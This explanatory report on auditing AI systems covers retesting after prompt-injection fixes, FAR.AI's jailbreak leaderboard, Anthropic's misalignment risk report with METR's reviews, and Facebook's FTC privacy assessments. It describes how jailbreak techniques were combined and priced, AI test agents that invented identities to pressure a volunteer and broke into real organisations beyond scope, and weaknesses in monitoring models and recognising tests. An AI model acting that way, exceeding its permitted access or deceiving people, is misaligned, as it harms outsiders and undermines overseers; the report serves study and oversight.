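Fable 5.1 was the most resistant of the three to known attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The filters stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but with 200 attempts the trained attacker still succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios on every model in the table.

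A score can also change because the test changed, even when the model is the same. In July 2026 The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports, and had Gray Swan test with more of its standard filters running. Auditors who compare one half-yearly review with the next should repeat some tests unchanged and report those results separately from the results of new tests.

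### Retesting a system that behaves randomly

CAISI's attack failed about half the time before OpenAI fixed anything, so a single failed attempt afterwards would have been very weak evidence that the fixes worked. The auditor needs to know how many failures in a row would be convincing.

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an auditor sees no successes, any value of p that would make this chance less than 5% is implausible. The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is therefore:

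p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Attempts, all failed | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

No successes in 300 attempts thus puts the success rate below about 1%. Even a rate that low can be a risk, because an attacker can keep trying. At 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

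The limit also applies only to the attacks the auditor tried. If all 600 attempts (30 documents tried 20 times each) in the insurer's January audit fail, the average success rate for those 30 documents is probably below 0.5%. But a dishonest garage would write its own invoice, and trying one document 20 times reveals little about a different one. For a new invoice, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 600, so the success rate could be as high as 10%, even if the 30 documents are typical of what attackers write. With the same 600 attempts, the auditor would learn more about new attacks by trying 300 documents twice each.

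Figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show that real attempts can be far from independent. When it controlled a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, according to VentureBeat. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some scenarios must have been easy to break and others very hard, so an average doesn't show which of the insurer's documents or tools are weak. The auditor should report results for each scenario as well as the total.

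Small differences before and after a fix can be due to chance. In the coding tests, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 without extended thinking rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when Anthropic's filters were on. Over 8,000 attempts, that is about 12 successes without the filters and 16 with them. A gap that small doesn't show that the filters did harm, and an equally small drop wouldn't show that a fix had worked.

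A retest should start with the old attacks under the same conditions, which can be hard to reproduce. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. In *Perplexing*, the security company ActiveFence found that Comet sometimes responded differently to the same attack in later conversations, possibly because of its memory or saved replies. Each attempt should therefore begin in a new conversation, and the auditor should record the model version and all the settings.

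The auditor then needs new attacks, preferably from someone who knows how the fix works and is trying to get around it. Testing the agent on harmless tasks is also useful. *BrowseSafe++* pairs each attacked page with a harmless version, which can reveal false alarms. A chatbot that refused every invoice would pass the insurer's injection test but be useless to customers.

New attacks appear quickly enough to matter between a January audit and a July one. Gray Swan held its competition in late 2025, in early 2026, and again in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan publishes the test environment, so the insurer's auditor could try newly written attacks there before adapting them to the chatbot.

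### Rules of engagement when the tester is an AI

CAISI used ChatGPT agent to help find the agent's own flaws. Testers who use AI this way need strict rules of engagement, which are written limits on what a test may touch. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of hacking ability in July 2026 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, hadn't specifically prohibited such behaviour and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live.

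Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into three real organisations during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and nobody had specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic thought at the time that a clear scope would probably have prevented the break-ins. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and put more of the blame on the models. When it reran part of one test with stronger hints that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

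Written limits are therefore not enough for an AI tester. The auditor should also block every out-of-scope system at the network level, have someone watch the test who can stop it, and agree in advance whom to call if the test reaches an outsider. The insurer's test copy, with its invented customers, provides much of this protection, but someone has to check before the first attack that the copy can't reach the live payment system or the open internet.

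## A public ranking of model safeguards: FAR.AI's leaderboard

The audits of WhatsApp, Comet and ChatGPT agent each covered one product, so they are little help to a customer choosing between products. Comparing separate audits can also mislead, since NCC Group and Trail of Bits rated the same WhatsApp flaws very differently. A public ranking avoids this problem because one tester runs the same tests on every product. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, launched such a ranking on 29 July 2026. Its AI Security Leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards reliably.

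### How FAR.AI put a price on breaking safeguards

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to help with something its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work on some requests but not others, so FAR.AI counted only "universal" jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They also collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and built software to combine them. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

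Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testers worked in three rounds. They first tried each combination on 8 requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on all 72. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini graded the replies. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of its grades and agreed with 89%. The grader rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but it missed 24% of the successful ones.

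The cost estimate is roughly:

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

It assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and drops weak combinations early. The conditions were nearly the same for every model. The main difference was that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned less before answering in the first round, which should have made them easier to break.

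### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found for biology |
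| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro "each broke for under $300". That is true of the averages, which divide the money spent on the random search by the number of jailbreaks found. The estimates by subject also account for near-identical jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably. By those estimates, Gemini cost more than $300 to break in every subject.

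The post also gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks, its "weakest domain". This figure appears to be another average, since the estimate for cyberattacks is $206, the highest of the four subjects in which Grok 4.5 broke. An attacker who skipped the early screening would pay far more, between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed attacker, but Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every assumption the testers tried.

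FAR.AI gives no total budget for the tests, but the average cost per jailbreak allows a partial estimate. The random search on Grok 4.5 found 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 each, so it cost about $3,700. The same calculation gives about $5,000 for Gemini. The expert combinations, the other models, staff time and outside reviewers would add to the total.

Expertise made a large difference. Of the experienced tester's 500 combinations, 77% worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject and 46% worked on Gemini. Someone with similar skills would probably succeed within the first few tries.

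The results for biology are less clear. According to the launch post, $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology in that model. This may be partly because the grader missed a third of the successful biology attacks in the staff's check, so an attack that worked on every biology request might have scored only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The grader probably missed fewer of the strongest attacks, since ten combinations passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3.

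### What "held" means

None of the 1,500 combinations tried against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on 75% or more of the requests in any subject. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests about explosives would not have counted as a success. The grader's mistakes probably don't explain this result, because FAR.AI's staff also read 200 random replies from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks.

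The $14,200 figure relies on the same calculation as a retest of an AI agent. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work. FAR.AI's software can produce more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 working ones might remain. The figure is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 on biology, so readers can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

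The testers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These attacks cost more to run but can work on well-defended models. Five days after the launch, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

In June, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after that jailbreak had been addressed, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

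### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, reliably gets practical help from its model in the five subjects.

FAR.AI based its passing standard on what some developers already achieve with publicly described methods. These include filters on requests and replies, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that some competing models have. Passing covers only the attacks tested, so a model may still be vulnerable to others.

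Buyers and governments have had little other information about how well safeguards work. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems. The wording would first need to be more precise, because the standard calls for "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", and both adjectives are open to argument. A contract could instead specify the set of attacks, the 75% threshold and the date of the test.

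### Warnings to developers, and what FAR.AI withheld

FAR.AI sent developers the full report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The public version leaves out details that would help someone repeat the attacks. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version.

Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic credited its investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

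Shah's objection has some merit, since the testers did not check whether the models' answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But the requests were about weapons and cyberattacks, and the grader counted only detailed, relevant answers, so it seems unlikely that most of Gemini's 249 jailbreaks were trivial. A severity scale would help settle the question. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google DeepMind, proposed rating jailbreaks by what the attacker gains, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

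FAR.AI's report and launch post don't mention any fixes by Google or SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. Unlike the WhatsApp audits, the ranking doesn't let readers see which flaws a developer has left open.

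The report doesn't name a funder. It thanks Nemesys Insights and Cyber Sierra for having experts review the test requests. FAR.AI also tests models before release for several developers, including OpenAI, whose model was one of the two that withstood the tests. This is a conflict of interest, although FAR.AI has publicised flaws in OpenAI's models before. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that in 2025 FAR.AI found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. That work may have given both companies useful practice against FAR.AI's methods.

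### What a customer can conclude

If the insurer is choosing a model for its chatbot, it can use the ranking as a free comparison that no single audit could provide. It shows that in July Google and SpaceXAI lacked protection that two other developers had, and the insurer can ask either company what has changed since.

Readers can infer very little from the leaderboard about whether customers' data is safe. FAR.AI tested whether a user can get dangerous help from a model, whereas a policyholder mostly needs to know whether someone else can access their files. The testers sent messages directly to each model, with no customer accounts, company documents or payment tools attached, so they could not have found the invoice trick, the open storage folder or the former employees who can still log in. A chatbot built on either GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5 could have all three problems or none.

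RiskRubric.ai, a scorecard described by the Cloud Security Alliance, addresses a question closer to the policyholder's: "Can I trust this model for my data and my customers?" It grades each model in six areas related to security. Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, though, it grades only the model, so the insurer would still have to examine its own tools and storage.

FAR.AI's ranking also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would rank first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

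Another gap in the leaderboard is that it covers only models that run on their developers' servers. FAR.AI argues that attackers will move on to whichever model is weakest, but the weakest may be one they can download and alter. The testers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model, to write many of their harmful requests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that downloadable models did worst in a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December.

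### How quickly the ranking goes out of date

FAR.AI began testing in the week of 29 June with the newest models it could get from four companies. Two weeks later it had to test again because three of the four had successors. It has promised to update the ranking with each major release, but the prices given here are from July and don't apply to newer models.

Grok 4.5 had none of the biology jailbreaks that the expert combinations had revealed in Grok 4.3. But it did no better in the other four subjects, and the random search found more jailbreaks overall than in Grok 4.3.

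A company's position can change a lot between editions of a ranking. In August the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own leaderboard. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third. F5 uses different tests from FAR.AI, so Grok 4.7 might still do badly on FAR.AI's, but a customer who ruled out Grok in July would have reason to reconsider it.

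Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models released since. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices. A model that is occasionally jailbroken could still count as unbroken in FAR.AI's ranking, as long as no single attack works on 75% of requests.

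Rankings are becoming harder to keep current. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that large tests are becoming too expensive to run. The insurer should therefore check the model version and test date whenever it consults a ranking.

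## Auditing a whole AI developer: assurance levels and METR's review of Anthropic

FAR.AI could test only models that companies offer to customers. On 15 July 2026, around the time of those tests, only Anthropic's staff used its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it Model 2. No leaderboard or product audit could have covered it, but someone could still have stolen it, and it could have done damage inside the company.

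In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors examine whole companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best. Auditors would see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

### What a test of one product misses

The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as help with cyberattacks
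- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal
- information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- social harms that emerge with use, such as addiction to AI

SOC 2 reports and the WhatsApp audits mostly concern information security, while FAR.AI's ranking concerns misuse.

For each kind of risk, the auditor verifies the developer's claims and evaluates its practices against the company's own policy, the law and good practice elsewhere in the industry. For example, if a developer claims that only 40 employees can copy its newest model, the auditor would check the access records to verify the number, then judge whether 40 is too many by those standards.

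Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat an examination of one part as if it settled how safe the whole is. Risk also depends on computing hardware and on governance, such as who has the authority to delay a release. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also loses money by waiting, and its managers may press safety staff to narrow their checks or approve a release early. Testing the finished product wouldn't reveal that pressure.

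The proposal also holds that an audit of a company building on a frontier model, such as the insurer, is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That seems too strict for some findings, because whether the insurer's storage folder is open to the internet doesn't depend on the AI developer. But the insurer's auditor should at least mark which conclusions rest on the developer's word.

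### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report "no serious problems" after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it reached. Each higher level takes more time and money because the auditors check more for themselves.

| Level | Access and breadth | Trust in the company's statements | What a good result can rule out | Judgement in January 2026 |
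|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of one system | Heavy | Some errors in claims about that system | The best of current practice; the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and a view of risks across the company | Less | More errors, including some outside the product | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
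| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Little | Subtle errors, but not every serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking | The auditor doesn't assume honesty | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer gives its auditor a list of the servers that hold its models, but the list omits one. An auditor who tests only the listed servers won't notice the omission. An auditor who also compares the list with purchase records will find the missing server if someone left it out by mistake. If managers hid the server and altered the purchase records to match, the auditor would need evidence that the company can't control.

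Getting that kind of evidence is still an unsolved problem, and Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and pilot projects on it. Phones running WhatsApp already do something similar on a small scale when they check a signed fingerprint of Meta's software instead of relying on Meta's assurances. Nobody can yet do this for an entire developer, including its training runs, staff decisions and unreleased models. If the proposal is right about feasibility, no current audit of a leading AI company can rule out determined deception by the company.

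### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It counts as unintended behaviour under the proposal, so a review of it isn't a security audit in the narrow sense. But the reviewer, like the insurer's auditor, must still decide how far to believe a company's account of itself.

Anthropic's August report covers its models as of 15 July 2026 and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Its previous report, in February, had put the risk at "very low". The argument has eight numbered claims, and most of them concern one of three things:

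- **Ability.** The models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful things without anyone noticing.
- **Inclination.** Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, on experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, on how it trained the current ones, and on tests of their behaviour.
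- **Safeguards.** If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would probably prevent it.

Anthropic's confidence varies considerably between claims. It considers it "likely" that its safeguards would stop catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" that they would stop such harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence. Claude also reviewed the assessment, but it is not an independent reviewer.

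### METR's verdict in October

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three of its staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument using only the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public one. They did not inspect Anthropic's systems for the review, which they call "relatively lightweight". It would sit near the bottom of the assurance scale.

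METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the whole published report would have thought too highly of this safeguard, and only a reviewer with the internal version could have pointed this out.

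A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the case for it. A bank's auditor, for example, might agree that nobody has robbed the vault this year but find that the alarm doesn't work. The auditor would then be agreeing about what robbers have done, not that the bank is secure.

The reviewers' doubt about their own methods matters because a verdict of "low" is informative only if they would probably have reached a different verdict had the risk been higher. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is higher than "low". Suppose also that reviewers reach a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is higher. The verdict then lowers the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 14%. If reviewers reached that verdict just 10% of the time when the risk was higher, the estimate would fall to about 3%. These rates are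 invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when their assumptions fail. METR's verdict depends mostly on what the models couldn't do, so it should lapse when Anthropic has a clearly more capable model. The verdict would have held for longer if the safeguards had been better. The review came out on 20 October, 97 days after the date it covers, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in between.

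### Two other reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed a section of the February report which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the section's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It also expected Anthropic to update the public report, so the review seems to have led to at least some corrections.

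In November METR published two documents based on much deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The public report's wording hid how close the estimated speed-up was to a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told readers of the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's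 main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

As with the monitoring examples, the public version was more reassuring than the private one, though the public sentence wasn't false. Two cases from one report don't prove a habit, but they are a good reason to have someone compare the private and public versions of any such report.

Outside reviewers also examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and the public version of their work was heavily redacted.

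### How often these reviews happen

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its own rules for managing catastrophic risks) called for a risk report every three to six months and required outside review only in certain circumstances. The exact terms may have changed since, as the August report lists later changes to the coverage dates and the rules on review. Less than five months passed between the February report and the date the August report covers.

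METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. More reviews followed in March, May, October and November 2026. For the March review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. METR therefore checked some part of Anthropic's case more than twice in a year, but each review dealt with one kind of risk, so together they don't amount to a full audit repeated on schedule.

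In June, METR (2026) described regular assessments of whole companies as more promising than assessing single models at release. It had already tried this with several developers at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Using the same dates for all four makes them easier to compare than separate reviews on different timetables would.

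### Six reviewers inside Anthropic

The November documents relied on a new form of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement is closer to what AAL-2 requires than a review of one document, although the reviewers still depend on Anthropic's systems for accurate records.

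Preparing records for METR helped Anthropic find a break-in it had missed, before METR's team arrived. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins that it disclosed that month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff collecting transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. They noticed the gap because they had to assemble a complete set for METR, whose analysis played no part in the discovery. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

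### Who pays the reviewer

Meta paid the firms that audited WhatsApp, and companies normally pay for their own SOC 2 reports. An auditor who depends on these fees has a reason not to upset the client. METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem by refusing cash from AI companies for its work.

In the polemical essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that this isn't enough and answers "No." METR accepts free use of the companies' models for research, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Its recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

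The essay's most serious objection is that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR disclosed both facts itself. The essay argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

METR's published work partly answers the concern that it might go easy on Anthropic. METR reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that its models may have crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer set on pleasing Anthropic would probably have left out at least one of these findings. But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in May, October and November. It may have thought the risk was low, or it may criticise details freely but hesitate to reach the conclusion that would harm Anthropic most. The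 published criticisms make the first explanation more likely, but they don't settle the matter.

SE Gyges also notes that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This objection is weaker against a review than against continuous supervision, because auditors always work from samples. It would matter a lot if anyone treated the work of six people as proof that nothing at Anthropic goes unseen.

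### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic invited METR and, as SE Gyges points out, could ask it to leave. A company with that power can influence a review without interfering in it, because the reviewers know they won't be invited back unless the first visit goes well. The company could also look for a more lenient reviewer next time.

Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, among other conditions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says it is in early talks with others. Several evaluators are harder to influence than one, but Anthropic picks them all. A law that requires an audit can set its own test of who counts as independent.

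Brundage and colleagues would limit this power with standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait for a set period before joining a developer, and developers' staff would have to wait before becoming auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A separate non-profit body, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A government would approve the body's standards.

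Three of the people listed on the proposal work for METR, which would have to follow these rules if anyone adopted them.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic had the right to stop publication of the October review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the new arrangement removes Anthropic's veto over publication. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, and METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted information.

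In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, despite the better terms. This is probably because deeper access gave METR much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts would especially want to see such evidence.

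Anthropic said it redacted the details because they were confidential and could help its competitors develop AI faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants AI development to slow down. A company that only cared about its lead over competitors would also want to withhold the details, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out passage which motive Anthropic had.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was giving a personal view. She argues that publishing the evidence would let competing developers copy safety methods that work, let outside scientists form their own opinions, and show everyone which evaluators do careful work and which are too friendly. The last benefit matters to the dispute about METR, because readers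 who could examine the evidence would have less need to ask about its staff's social ties.

Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet for work on whether humans could lose control of AI. Companies' claims about that risk are too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Information security is easier to audit because the claim that 40 people can copy a model is specific enough to check, and published checklists such as the AI Controls Matrix give auditors criteria to test against. A company-wide audit could therefore reach firm conclusions about model theft and staff access well before it could about misalignment.

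Cotra accepts that full disclosure isn't realistic for either subject. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the complete report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator could then check whether the redactions were justified. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for what the August report disclosed, provided that it hasn't left out the worst. Currently, only outsiders to whom Anthropic gives access can judge whether it has.

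## Audits required by law: Facebook's two-yearly assessments and the Illinois act

METR could review Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. A government can require a company to undergo reviews, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did with Facebook (now Meta). In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of promising users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled, and the settlement became a binding order in July 2012. Under the terms described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011), an independent professional would assess Facebook's privacy programme within 180 days, then every other year for 20 years.

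A security audit checks mainly for ways to reach data without permission. A privacy assessment also covers misuse of the data by people and companies that have permission, which was Facebook's worst problem in these years.

### PwC's opinion and the Cambridge Analytica disclosures

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) carried out the assessments due in 2013, 2015 and 2017. It interviewed Facebook's staff and watched controls at work, in person or online. Its third report, dated 12 April 2017, covers the two years to 11 February 2017. In that report, as in the earlier two, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

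In March 2018 Facebook acknowledged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. The data came from a survey app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University. About 270,000 people used the app and agreed to share their data for academic purposes, but the app also collected data about their friends, who had not agreed. The final estimate was 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who used the app.

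According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), the app collected the data in 2014, when Facebook still allowed apps to do this, and Facebook learned in late 2015 that the developer had sold it. PwC's second assessment therefore covered the period when the data was collected, and its third covered the period when Facebook learned of the sale. The readable parts of the third report don't show whether Facebook told PwC about the sale.

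The public could read even those parts only because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, requested them under freedom of information law. EPIC (2018) received a redacted copy that April and sued for the rest. A year later, Facebook prepared to join the case to block further disclosure (Brody, 2019, *Facebook Files Lawsuit to Stop the Release of Reports*).

In July 2019 the US Department of Justice alleged in a court filing that Facebook had violated the 2012 order. It alleged that Facebook had misled users about how to stop their friends' apps from collecting their data, and had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks, although PwC had found the programme's controls effective three times. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations.

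### Why a passed assessment missed the problem

FTC officials had described the assessments as audits that would check whether Facebook kept its promises. Gray (2018) explains why they did much less in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*. Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, chose the attestation model, in which accountants test managers' statements about their own controls. Gray thinks the reports were probably SOC 2 attestations, the type OpenAI and Amazon now give their business customers.

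Under this model the company also chooses the criteria. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. Google's had seven points, including that the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this to an athlete designing a high-jump bar and then jumping over it, while the certifier confirms only that the jump took place.

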